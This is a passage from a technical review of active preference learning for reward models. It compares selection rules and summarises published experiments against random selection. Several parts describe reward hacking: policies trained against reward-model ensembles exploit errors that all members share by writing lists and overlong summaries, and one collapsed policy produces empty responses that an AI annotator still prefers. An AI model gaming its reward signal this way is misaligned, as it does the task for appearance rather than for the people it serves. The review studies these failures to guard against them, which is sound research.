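Varied pretraining did not remove the errors that all the ensemble's members shared. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward measured factual accuracy, the policy wrote short summaries with few numbers. Training against individual members produced the same kinds of change, so averaging could not cancel the errors. The researchers suggest that all the reward models extend the same patterns far from the labelled data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) is more optimistic. However, its experiments used a simulated annotator,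 whereas most of Eisenstein's reward models learned from human preferences.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show mathematically why disagreement misses such errors. Suppose each of J members makes an error c + uⱼ, where c is common to all of them and uⱼ is its own. If these parts are independent, then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = [(J − 1)/J] × Var(u)

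The second formula, for expected disagreement, does not include the shared error c. If the shared and individual errors each have a variance of 0.5, averaging 100 members reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.505, which is about as good as averaging two independent reward models. Raising Var(c) to 2 would increase the average's error variance to 2.005 but leave the expected disagreement at 0.495.

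No other calculation on the scores can recover an error that all ensemble members share. If every member adds one point for lists, people may value lists that much or may be indifferent to them. The scores would be identical in both cases, so only outside evidence such as human labels can show which is true.

In Afrin and Shihab's tests with real reward models, an ensemble of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. The true figure may be higher than 1.5, because they measured errors against another learned model. Any mistake in that model looks like an error shared by the whole ensemble.

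Using models from different developers may help less than expected. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that the errors of leading AI judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42 on a standard preference benchmark, compared with 0.40 between Gemini judges. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. Leading and open-weight judges shared fewer errors across the two groups than within each, so an ensemble that mixes them could still be worth testing.

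### Reading the two signals together

Disagreement and distance have different blind spots, so a team can learn more from both than from either alone.

| | Close to labelled responses | Far from labelled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Members agree | The score is probably sound, apart from any bias that all members learned from the labels. | The members may share an error, or the reward model may have generalised correctly. Only human labels can tell. |
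| Members disagree | The labels are sparse or conflicting on a fine distinction. More will help if people agree with one another. | The labels say little about this comparison. New ones are likely to change the reward model. |

The top-right cell is the most dangerous during policy training. The overlong summaries in Eisenstein's study would probably have fallen there, and a team that looked only at disagreement would have missed them. The cell may also contain many good answers in an unfamiliar style, so a team should label a few dozen answers from it before buying labels in bulk.

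The team should set the cut-offs using held-out labelled comparisons, for example at the values that only 5% of them exceed. If it instead flags the top fifth of every new batch, it will flag a fifth even when nothing has changed. It also helps to compare the length of current responses, and how often they use lists, with the labelled data. This would have revealed both of Eisenstein's examples without any uncertainty estimate.

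### Testing a signal on audit labels

Before paying for labels on comparisons that score high on a signal, the team should check that the reward model makes more mistakes on them. The random audit set suits this check because it includes both low-scoring and high-scoring comparisons. The team calculates each signal before adding the audit labels to the training data, then sorts the comparisons by that signal and counts the reward model's errors in each part of the range.

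Suppose the team sorts 400 audit comparisons by disagreement and divides them into four groups of 100. The reward model differs from people on 17 comparisons in the group with the least disagreement, and on 22, 27 and 34 in the next three. The error rate doubles from the lowest group to the highest, and the difference of 17 points has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. Disagreement probably does predict errors here, but 400 labels would often be too few to detect a weaker relationship.

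The error rate may rise because the signal picks out comparisons on which people disagree, in which case more labels might not help. The team can use the second labels it collected on part of the audit set to estimate how much of the error comes from such disagreement. If annotators agree on 75% of the highest group, a perfect predictor would be wrong on 15% to 25% of it, so at least 9 points of the 34% error are avoidable. If they agree on only 60%, a perfect predictor would be wrong on 28% to 40%, and more labels might achieve nothing. With about 50 double-labelled comparisons in each group, the agreement rate has a margin of error of 12 points or more, so the team may need extra second labels in the highest group.

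A second annotator's label on the same comparison also helps show whether an ensemble's members disagree because data is missing or because people disagree. Suppose half the members give response A a 90% chance of being preferred and the other half give it 10%. For one annotator, the ensemble predicts an even chance, just as it would if every member gave A 50%. But the divided ensemble implies that two annotators will agree 82% of the time, while the united one implies 50%. If annotators agree much less often than the divided ensemble implies, its spread reflects human disagreement rather than missing data. Dwaracherla and colleagues used a similar test that scores predictions for several labels jointly. Their ensemble was about as accurate as a single reward model on one label at a time but much better on the joint test.

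A simulated annotator allows a cleaner check of whether disagreement within an ensemble predicts its errors, because the annotator's exact choice probabilities are known. Gleave and Irving trained one on a large set of human comparisons of summaries, used it to label data for an ensemble, and measured how far the ensemble's probabilities were from the annotator's. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, where 1 would mean that both ranked the comparisons in the same order. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated on human labels, so disagreement can predict errors poorly even when calibration is good. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model, and Eisenstein's later results support this.

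The team should choose a signal on the previous round's audit set, using the reward model from before those labels entered training, and confirm it on the new audit set, to avoid relying on a signal that did well by luck. It should repeat the test after each policy update, because a signal that found the reward model's errors on one policy's outputs may miss its errors on the next policy's. If the error rate is about the same in every group, the team should label random comparisons until it has a better signal.

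## Choosing which comparisons people label

Once a signal has predicted the reward model's errors on an audit set, the team needs an acquisition rule that uses the signal to choose which comparisons annotators label. Labelling the comparisons with the most uncertain reward model predictions may do little to improve the policy, because those predictions can be uncertain when people are evenly split or when the policy almost never writes responses of that kind.

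Three invented pairs show how the common rules differ. Suppose five reward models give these probabilities that a person prefers the first response:

- **Pair A:** 0.5 from all five
- **Pair B:** 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5
- **Pair C:** 0.95 from all five

| Rule | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy (bits) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | A or B |
| Variance of the predictions | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | B |
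| Expected information gain (bits) | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | B |
| Size of the average score gap | 0 | 0 | 2.94 | C |

### Predictive entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable the label is. If p is the average predicted probability, then

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This score is highest, at 1 bit, when p is 50%. Its main advantage is that a team needs only one reward model to compute it. However, it rates pairs A and B equally, although the models disagree only on B.

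The same name also covers a different quantity. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, measure the entropy of the policy's own responses to a prompt x. They sample N responses and calculate

H(x) ≈ −(1/N) Σ log π(yₙ|x)

This selects prompts that the policy might answer in many different ways, and it needs no reward model. But a request for a poem will score highly regardless of how good the poems are. Long answers also tend to score higher than short ones, because the log-probabilities add up over every word.

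### Variance and expected information gain

Both of these rules look for disagreement among the K members of an ensemble:

variance = (1/K) Σ (pₖ − p)²

information gain = H(p) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ)

Information gain is how much one label should reveal about which member is right. On pair B, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, but the members' individual predictions have an average entropy of only 0.68 bits because most members are fairly confident. The gain is the difference, 0.32 bits. On pair A, both entropies are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley.

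The two rules usually agree, but information gain puts more weight on disagreement about near-certain outcomes. Two members that predict 1% and 11% have the same variance as two that predict 45% and 55%, but their information gain is about five times as high.

Neither rule can find a mistake that every member makes, so both would miss one on pair C.

### D-optimal design

Optimal design comes from the statistics of experiments, and it looks at the features of a comparison instead of the ensemble's votes. D-optimal design uses the matrix H from the Bayesian last layer (not to be confused with entropy). It chooses comparisons that make the determinant of H as large as possible, which shrinks the range of plausible weights in the reward model's final layer. A new comparison with embedding difference u multiplies the determinant by

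1 + p(1 − p) uᵀH⁻¹u

In the earlier two-number example, people had labelled 100 pairs that differed in the first number and none that differed in the second. Labelling another evenly matched pair that differs in the first number would raise the determinant by 1%, while labelling one that differs by a unit in the second would raise it by 25%. The rule therefore spreads labels over kinds of difference people have not yet judged. It can't rank pairs A, B and C without their embeddings.

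*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar rule to the policy itself. Direct preference optimization (DPO) treats β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] as a response's implicit reward, where π is the policy and ρ is the starting model. In place of embeddings, *ActiveDPO* uses the gradient of this reward, which shows how training on the response would change the policy. It compresses each gradient, for example to 8,192 numbers, and scales all gradients to the same magnitude. Without this scaling, the rule would favour short responses, because longer ones have smaller gradients.

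D-optimal design ignores whether the winner is already clear. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) makes the same criticism of G-optimal design, which reduces the largest prediction variance in the pool. Suppose the plausible score gaps run from 1 to 5 for one pair and from −0.3 to 0.5 for another. The first pair gets the label because its range is wider, even though the winner is the same at every value in that range.

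### Labelling pairs whose winner is in doubt

Zhao and Jun's alternative subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the uncertainty about it:

remaining uncertainty = (half-width of the interval) − |estimated gap|

This is 2 − 3 = −1 for the range from 1 to 5 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for the range from −0.3 to 0.5, so people label the second pair. Of the three invented pairs, the rule selects B.

They also prove a guarantee for a more elaborate algorithm. With high probability, it learns which response people prefer in every pair in a fixed pool. Earlier guarantees covered the worst pool imaginable, but theirs depends on the pairs actually present. The main term in the number of labels is the value, for the hardest pair, of

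(variance of the estimated gap) / (true gap)²

when labels are divided among the pairs in the best possible way. A pool with clear winners therefore needs few labels, and close contests push the number up. No method with the same reliability can improve on this main term by more than a constant factor, leaving aside logarithms. The factor grows as preferences become more lopsided.

Suppose d pairs each test a different feature, and every gap is 1 except for one small gap ε. A rule that only reduces variance needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it labels every pair as many times as the hardest one requires. Labelling by remaining uncertainty needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, those figures are 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

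The guarantee is no use for setting a budget. With ten features, a pool of 1,000 pairs and a 5% chance of failure, the constants in the algorithm's warm-up phase alone imply more than three million labels. The proof also requires people to relabel all the comparisons from the main phase at the end, because its error formula doesn't hold when comparisons are chosen in response to earlier answers. The simpler remaining-uncertainty rule needs neither the warm-up nor the relabeling.

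The goal of finding the winner of a close pair is also questionable. With a reward gap of 0.1, people would split 52.5% to 47.5%, and finding the winner takes about 100 times as many labels as with a gap of 1. Those labels would improve the policy by almost nothing.

### Double Thompson sampling

Some rules choose which two responses to compare for each prompt, instead of ranking ready-made pairs. Double Thompson sampling draws one plausible reward function at random, for example one member of the ensemble, and takes the response that it scores highest. It then makes a second, independent draw to find the other response:

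y₁ = argmax r⁽¹⁾(x, y), y₂ = argmax r⁽²⁾(x, y)

If both draws lead to the same response, the team has to draw again or choose a second response some other way. With only the two responses in pair C to choose from, this would happen every time.

The rule is meant to find the best response without wasting labels on poor ones. It is likely to select a response only if some plausible reward function ranks that response first, so it often compares two strong responses. That suits a search for the best response, but Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) argue in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that such close comparisons make weak training data.

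### Rules that seek a large gap

Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules that do the opposite. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws two reward functions, then pairs the response that one scores highest with the response that the other scores lowest:

y₁ = argmax r⁽¹⁾(x, y), y₂ = argmin r⁽²⁾(x, y)

DeltaUCB avoids the random draws and takes the pair with the largest optimistic gap:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) + β[σ(y₁) + σ(y₂)]

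Here r is the average score across the ensemble, σ is the spread of a response's scores, and β (unrelated to the KL penalty) sets how much uncertainty counts. With β at zero, DeltaUCB would choose pair C from the invented examples, but a large enough β could make it choose pair B. If we use the spread of B's score gap, about 1.64, in place of the two responses' separate spreads, DeltaUCB would switch to B at a β of about 1.8.

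The argument for labeling pairs with a large reward gap is that a clear contrast gives the policy a less noisy signal than a choice between two similar answers. For DPO, Muldrew and colleagues filter prompts by entropy, generate a pair of answers for each, and label the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. They want to find the model's confident mistakes early, because DPO makes its largest updates when a label contradicts a confident prediction.

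This second argument holds only if the model is wrong very often. Ignoring how much the responses differ, a label on pair C has a weight of 0.95 if it contradicts the prediction and 0.05 if it confirms it. A label on pair A has a weight of 0.5 either way. C would therefore produce the larger update on average only if the model were wrong more than half the time when it is 95% confident.

Large-gap rules also make poor use of human labelers, because people usually confirm the reward model's prediction. Much of the benefit may come from having both a good and a bad response in the training data, which doesn't always require a human label. One baseline in the study paired a small model's response with a much larger model's and assumed the larger model's response was better.

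A team also needs varied responses to find large gaps in quality. Melikidze and colleagues drew responses from 30 different models, whereas two samples from one trained policy may be almost equally good. The researchers found that random pairs did well for training a separate reward model, and suggest that variety matters more for that purpose than the size of the gap.

Later papers can misdescribe these rules. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tests a two-stage rule modelled on Muldrew's. *CoAct* (2026) uses Muldrew's gap rule as a baseline but describes it as choosing the smallest gaps, when the original chooses the largest. A team that borrows a rule can avoid this mistake by checking in the original paper whether it selects the highest or lowest scores.

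### A better reward model or a better policy

Every rule that reduces the reward model's error is useful only if the policy also improves, and Feng and colleagues show one reason why it may not. Reward-model training penalises errors in predicted choices, while errors in scores affect the policy. Suppose the true score gap between two responses is 1 and the model estimates 0. It predicts that people will choose the better response 50% of the time instead of 73%, an error of 23 points. If the true gap is 4 and the model estimates 3, it predicts 95.3% instead of 98.2%, an error of 3 points. The estimated gap is off by 1 in both cases, but training barely corrects the second error.

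Their method, PILAF, compensates by changing how the policy writes the responses that people compare. It uses two variants of the current policy π, one tilted towards responses with a high implicit reward r and one tilted away from them:

π⁺(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) exp(r(x, y))

π⁻(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) exp(−r(x, y))

Some pairs have one response from each variant, and the rest are ordinary pairs from π. In the theoretical version, the mixture multiplies the frequency of a pair with score gap g by an amount proportional to

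e^g + 2 + e^(−g)

This expression equals 4 for a tie and about 22 for a gap of 3, so pairs with a gap of 3 become 5.5 times as common relative to ties. Training responds 5.5 times less strongly to a small score error at that gap than at a tie, so the two effects cancel.

The practical version of PILAF uses the two variants, π⁺ and π⁻, for half the pairs. With β at 0.1, π⁺ increases the policy's departure from the starting model by 10% at each word, and π⁻ reduces it by 10%. Generating a pair takes about 1.5 times as much computing, but the number of labels stays the same. In the first round, PILAF has no effect because the policy and the starting model are identical.

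Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on an 8-billion-parameter policy, using a reward model of the same size to simulate the annotator. In the second round of DPO, PILAF matched the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training and correspondingly fewer labels. It finished with a higher reward than ordinary sampling (−9.80 against −10.16) and a lower KL divergence (25 against 35). No human annotators took part, so the saving in human labels is still a prediction.

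By the same theory, a pair is informative when people are close to evenly split on it and the two responses have very different gradients. An even split alone is not enough, because two nearly identical answers also produce one. PILAF still favors pairs with wide gaps, because the extra pairs make up for each one being less informative.

### Labels on behaviour the policy has left behind

A selection rule can also improve the reward model in places the policy no longer visits. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated agent that had to cross a square to reach a goal. They used ensemble variance to choose clips for labelling from everything the agent had done so far. Most of the chosen clips showed places the current policy no longer visited, so the labels did little to help it reach the goal.

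To fix this, the researchers chose clips at random from recent behaviour, usually the agent's last ten attempts. On six simulated movement tasks, their full method beat PEBBLE with the disagreement rule by a wide margin. Clip selection was not the only cause, because the method also changed how the agent reused old experience and made extra training examples by cropping each labelled clip. But performance fell when the researchers drew 20% or 50% of the comparisons from the agent's whole history.

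Comparing only fresh responses from the current policy avoids the bias towards early responses and most of this problem. But even a fresh pool contains oddities. Suppose 1% of the prompts are garbled and the ensemble disagrees most about those. If the team labels the 2% of the pool with the most disagreement, half its labels will go to garbled prompts. Drawing the pool from real traffic and limiting how many labels any one kind of prompt can receive would reduce the damage.

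### Choosing a whole batch

Annotators label comparisons in batches of hundreds or thousands, but most acquisition rules score each comparison as if it were the only one being labeled. If pair B has ten near-duplicates, each scores 0.32 bits, for a total of 3.2 bits. Yet identifying which of five equally plausible ensemble members is right yields at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. After a few of the near-duplicates are labeled, the rest add very little information.

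Melo and colleagues observed this on a dataset of Reddit summaries that people had already compared. When they chose each batch by information gain alone, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. Calculating the joint information gain of a whole batch would solve the problem, but the number of possible combinations makes it impractical. They instead add a bonus for unfamiliar prompts:

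score = (information gain) + β × (novelty of the prompt)

Here β sets the weight of the bonus. A prompt's novelty is high when it has few neighbours in the language model's embedding space and few of those have already been selected. After each choice, the method updates the count of selected neighbours, so similar prompts lose part of their bonus. With this update, almost every batch contained only distinct prompts. Melo and colleagues acknowledge the risk that nonsensical prompts may be scattered across the embedding space and so score as novel.

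D-optimal design handles duplicates more naturally. Its matrix depends on which comparisons the team has selected and barely on people's answers, so the team can update it before any labels arrive, as Lin and colleagues do. In the two-number example, selecting one evenly matched pair of the unfamiliar kind cuts the variance for the next such pair from 1 to 0.8, and selecting four cuts it to 0.5.

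Simple limits may be enough to keep a batch varied. A team can allow one comparison per prompt, cluster the prompts by embedding, and cap each cluster's share of the batch. With 2,000 labels and 100 clusters, the average is 20 labels per cluster, so a cap of 40 still lets the most uncertain clusters receive up to twice that.

Whatever rule the team uses to select comparisons, it should choose part of every batch at random. Only random comparisons are likely to expose an error that all the ensemble members share, and they keep common, easy cases in the training data. If the team labels 2,000 comparisons from a pool of 20,000 and picks 600 of them at random, every comparison in the pool has at least a 3% chance of selection, so the team can later weight the training labels to represent the pool. The random comparisons should come from the current policy's responses. Hu's results are a reason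 to avoid sampling from the whole history, but they don't count against random choice itself.

### Changing the rule between rounds

At the start of a programme, there may be too few labels for ensemble disagreement to be informative. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, found that image classifiers benefited most from labels on typical images when each round had between one and ten labels per class, but from labels on images the classifier was uncertain about when there were many labels.

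TypiClust, a method for small labelling budgets, first learns an embedding from unlabelled images. It then divides the images into clusters and selects the most typical image in each of the largest clusters that have no label yet for labelling. The closer an image is to its 20 nearest neighbours, the more typical it is.

Poor uncertainty estimates did not fully explain the poor results. The researchers trained a separate network on every label in the dataset and used it to find the images that were truly hard to classify. When labels were scarce, choosing those images worked even worse than the usual uncertainty rules.

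Hacohen and colleagues model the data as an easy region and a hard one, and ask where one more label would reduce the total error most. If errors fall exponentially as labels accumulate, the best region to label shifts from the easy one to the hard one as the budget grows. Their proof requires errors to fall faster than any power of the number of labels, so whether the result applies to preference data depends partly on how quickly errors fall there.

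Other learning curves give different answers in the same model. If error falls with the square root of the number of labels, as in the two-round model above, extra labels always help more in the hard region. If each doubling of the number of labels brings the same gain, which is roughly what Anthropic saw with its reward models, neither region should get extra labels and it is best to choose comparisons at random.

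Several other things would also have to hold:

- Comparisons that lie close together in the embedding would have to be ones that people judge in the same way. Two prompts about the same illness can be close together even if one pair of answers differs in accuracy and the other only in tone.
- One label would have to say something reliable about its neighbours. A photograph of a dog has one right label, but people often disagree about which of two answers is better.
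- The typical cases would have to stay typical. The policy's responses change after every update, so the team would need to recalculate typicality each round.
- The first purchase would have to be small for the task. A reward model that starts from a pretrained language model may be past the low-budget stage after 4,000 labels, and nobody has shown where that stage ends for preferences.

Without such evidence, a cautious plan for the 20,000-label example would use the first round's 4,000 training labels on random prompts, one comparison each, and check that no large cluster is missing. This keeps the variety of TypiClust without favouring typical cases. From the second round, 600 of every 2,000 training labels could stay random, and the other 1,400 could go to comparisons of the current policy's responses selected by information gain, subject to the cluster caps. If the team trains with DPO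 and has no separate reward model, DRTS or DeltaUCB is a better candidate for the targeted share. These proportions are a judgement and should change if the selection signal stops predicting errors on the audit set.

Hacohen and Weinshall (2023), in *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited*, propose testing which stage a programme has reached, then using one strategy at a time. In their theory, random selection is best at the crossover between stages. A team could try a similar test with labels it already has by retraining the reward model twice, once without 500 typical comparisons and once without 500 uncertain ones, to see which removal lowers agreement more. But removing 500 of 4,000 labels will usually change agreement by less than a 400-label audit can detect, so only a large difference would justify changing the selection rule.

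## Whether targeted selection beats random selection

Random selection is a strong baseline because it requires no extra computation and, if the comparisons come from the current policy, already concentrates labels on the responses that matter. Published tests of whether targeted selection does better have produced mixed results. Some experiments with AI annotators found large gains, while two tests with human labels found none. The studies also differ in what they selected from and how they used the labels afterwards, which explains much of the conflict.

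### Separating fresh responses from selected ones

Asghari and colleagues ran a large test with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma policy and 200,000 training prompts. Their simulated annotator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. For each pair of responses, it calculated a choice probability and then drew the choice at random with that probability. The researchers compared four methods:

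- **Offline:** the starting policy writes all the responses, and the reward model and policy are each trained once.
- **Periodic:** after every 25,600 labels, the researchers retrain both models on all labels so far, and the new policy writes the next responses.
- **Online:** both models are updated after every 64 labels. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the annotator compares two of them picked at random.
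- **Information-directed:** this works like the online method, except that the annotator compares the two responses on which an ensemble's predictions vary most.

The outcome measure was the win rate, which is the average probability across 1,000 new prompts that the annotator would prefer the trained policy's response to the starting policy's. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method matched the win rate that the offline method reached with 200,000.

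That tenfold saving comes from two changes. Comparing offline with online training measures the value of fresh responses and frequent updates, and comparing online with information-directed training measures the value of selection. All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and the information-directed method did best. The researchers published win-rate curves but no figures for each method, so the saving can't be divided precisely between the two changes.

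The comparison between the last two methods is fairly well controlled. Both chose from the 120 possible pairs of 16 responses per prompt, and neither chose the prompts. The information-directed reward model had a larger output network, but enlarging that network did not improve the other methods.

A programme with a few large rounds has less to gain from these results. Updating after every 64 labels would mean more than 300 updates for a budget of 20,000, with annotation and training constantly alternating. Five rounds of 4,000 labels are closer to the periodic method, which had not yet refreshed its policy once at 20,000 labels. With frequent updates, the policy's performance also eventually collapsed unless the researchers added a small positive constant to every training signal or accepted weaker results.

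Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving, with one million labels doing the work of a billion offline ones. They fitted each method's win rate with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the win rate is 50%, and b sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Under this formula, the saving grows in proportion to n raised to the power (b₂/b₁ − 1), where b₁ belongs to the offline method and b₂ to the information-directed one. A saving of 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million implies that b₂ is about 2.2 times b₁.

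The projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as there were training prompts. It also assumes that the win rate approaches 100% as labels accumulate, rather than levelling off below that. The tenfold result is much better supported, although the same simulator labelled the data and judged the policies, so a policy that had learned the simulator's quirks would have looked better than it was.

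*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) also reports a saving in labels, with policies of one to eight billion parameters. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each member of an ensemble votes for the best. A reward model acting as the annotator labels a pair when the votes are split, and the ensemble supplies the label when they mostly agree. With the two smaller policies, this method beat ordinary online DPO for the same number of annotator labels. However, the policy also trained on the ensemble's labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from selection.

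### A large gain for policies and a small one for reward models

Melikidze and colleagues tested several selection rules on about 60,000 prompts, each answered by 30 models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. A 235-billion-parameter language model acted as the annotator and scored responses from 1 to 5. For each rule, the researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model on the selected pairs.

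The table shows the policy's average gain on four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general helpfulness. It also shows the reward model's gain on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. The policy started at 0.506 and the reward model at 0.290. The last column gives the average difference between the annotator's scores for the preferred and rejected responses.

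| Selection rule | Policy gain | Reward-model gain | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 | 0.96 |
| InfoMax (most uncertain pair) | +0.016 | +0.297 | 0.51 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 | 0.27 |
| DRTS (wide gap) | +0.127 | +0.312 | 2.78 |
| DeltaUCB (wide gap) | +0.120 | +0.339 | 2.59 |
| Small model against large model, no labels | +0.137 | +0.100 | 1.63 |

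The policy improved more than 2.5 times as much with the two wide-gap rules as with random selection. As few as 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules gave better results than 60,000 random ones. Much of this advantage came from the helpfulness benchmark, but on the other three benchmarks the average gain was still 0.083 with DRTS, compared with 0.036 with random selection.

This is a weak argument for spending human labels on wide-gap pairs, because the baseline in the last row gave the highest policy gain without any preference labels.

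For the reward model, random selection was nearly as good as InfoMax and DRTS. InfoMax was only 0.019 ahead, and the researchers treat differences below 0.02 on this benchmark as insignificant. DeltaUCB led by 0.061, but when the researchers repeated the two wide-gap rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, with five random seeds, the reward-model gains averaged 0.277 and 0.282, almost the same as the 0.278 for random selection in the main experiment. The policy gains held up better, at 0.114 and 0.101.

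The rules that use uncertainty estimates also had the advantage of tuned settings, which random selection does not have. For each rule, the researchers tried settings from a grid of 12 combinations and kept the best according to the final benchmark scores. A human-labelling programme could not do this, because each combination could select different pairs and so require new labels.

Two further experiments limit the policy result. The first replaced DPO with IPO and SimPO, two other methods that train a policy directly on labelled pairs. Random selection improved to +0.123 with IPO and +0.166 with SimPO, while DRTS reached +0.158 and +0.181. The lead of DRTS over random selection shrank from 0.081 with DPO to 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO, and the SimPO lead is no larger than the variation between SimPO runs. InfoMax reduced the average score by 0.264 with IPO.

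The second experiment varied the pool of models. DRTS gave a policy gain of 0.112 with all 30 models, 0.017 with only the 15 largest, and 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest together. Responses sampled from one well-trained policy are probably more like those from the pool of large models.

### When the policy supplies all the responses

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection among a policy's own fresh responses. The researchers used online DPO to train four policies of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, with 10,000 examples each for harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. Reward models and GPT-5-family language models acted as annotators. The researchers selected examples with the two-stage rule modelled on Muldrew's, which combines high policy entropy with a wide gap in implicit reward.

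The results cover 27 combinations of goal, policy and annotator, each with three random seeds. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of them, including all six with a GPT-5 annotator. The largest gap among those six was between win rates of 85% for random selection and 66% for targeted selection, both measured against the starting policy. Many of the other differences were small compared with the variation between seeds.

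Targeted selection prevented some collapses. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness, its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell under random selection by 9.6 points with one reward model as annotator and 12.4 with another, but barely changed under targeted selection. Collapses were easy to miss from the win rate alone. In one Gemma-2B run, the policy ended up giving only empty responses, yet the annotator still preferred it more than 70% of the time.

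This protection was unreliable. Average benchmark accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations under random selection and in three under targeted selection. In one of those three, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with targeted selection but gained 1.1 with random selection. The large variation between seeds suggests that a single failed run often caused the drop, so the difference between six and three is weak evidence of protection. A team can also guard against collapse by running a few benchmarks and reading some responses after each update.

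With targeted selection, one cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. The extra computing time is a serious drawback when an AI annotator answers almost instantly, but it matters much less with human annotators, who may take several minutes over a single comparison.

Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern policy's own responses are so informative that it learns most of what it can from random pairs. The experiment is consistent with that, but it tested only one rule, which combines policy entropy with a wide gap and does not measure the reward model's uncertainty. The result is good evidence against that rule but little evidence about the ensemble rule that Asghari and colleagues used.

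### Two tests with human labels

Gleave and Irving tested selection on about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries that people had already labeled. For each label, the program drew 16 comparisons at random, picked the one that a selection rule ranked highest, and revealed the person's choice. It collected 4,096 labels this way to train a reward model with 417 million parameters.

The experiment compared random selection with three other rules for choosing which comparisons to label: those with predictions closest to 50%, those with the highest ensemble variance, and those picked by a version of Thompson sampling. Over five random seeds, none of the three led to significantly better predictions of people's choices than random selection did. The last two relied on the ensemble, whose disagreement was only a weak guide to error.

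This result is also limited because the reward model was small by current standards and the rules could choose only among existing pairs. Gleave and Irving note that newly written pairs might have been more informative.

Zhou and Biyik used crowdworkers' labels from an earlier project on 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk or steering through a maze. They compared five methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and used each to select pairs of clips by expected information gain. None of the five did better with selected pairs than with random ones, and none predicted the crowdworkers' choices well with either.

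The same methods had done better with simulated labels, roughly 5% to 15% of which were deliberately wrong. With those labels, selection by information gain significantly improved three of the five methods, including the ordinary ensemble. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the crowd's labels mixed the preferences of several people, which a single reward function can't represent. The result shows that a gain measured with a consistent simulated annotator can disappear with real ones. For language models it is only a reason for caution, because the reward models were tiny networks trained on fewer than 100 labels.

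In the experiments with simulated labels, some methods produced reward models that predicted preferences clearly better than others, but the policies trained on those reward models all performed about equally well.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Selection rule | Available responses | Annotator | Model and outcome | Compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Ensemble variance | 16 fresh responses per prompt | Reward model | Win rate of a 9B policy | Better |
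| Singhal and colleagues | Split ensemble votes | 20 fresh responses per prompt | Reward model | Win rate of 1B to 8B policies | Better, with extra AI labels |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Wide gap | One response from each of 30 models | Language model | Benchmark scores of an 8B policy | Much better with DPO |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Wide gap or InfoMax | One response from each of 30 models | Language model | Benchmark score of an 8B reward model | Little reliable difference |
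| Oh and colleagues | Policy entropy, then wide gap | Fresh responses | Reward models and language models | Win rate of 1.7B to 7B policies | Mixed, more often worse |
| Gleave and Irving | Uncertainty, variance or Thompson sampling | 16 existing pairs at a time | People | Accuracy of a 417M reward model | No significant difference |
| Zhou and Biyik | Information gain | Existing pairs of clips | Crowdworkers | Fit of small reward models for control tasks | No better |

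The most puzzling contrast is between two methods that follow almost the same principle. Asghari and colleagues did very well by choosing the pair with the most variable predictions, but InfoMax gave one of the smallest policy gains in Melikidze's experiments.

The most likely explanation is that DPO trains the policy on the same pairs that people label. InfoMax often selected responses from small, erratic models because the quality of those responses was hard to predict. The preferred responses in its pairs scored only 3.7 on average, compared with 4.5 for random selection, so the policy was learning to imitate mediocre answers.

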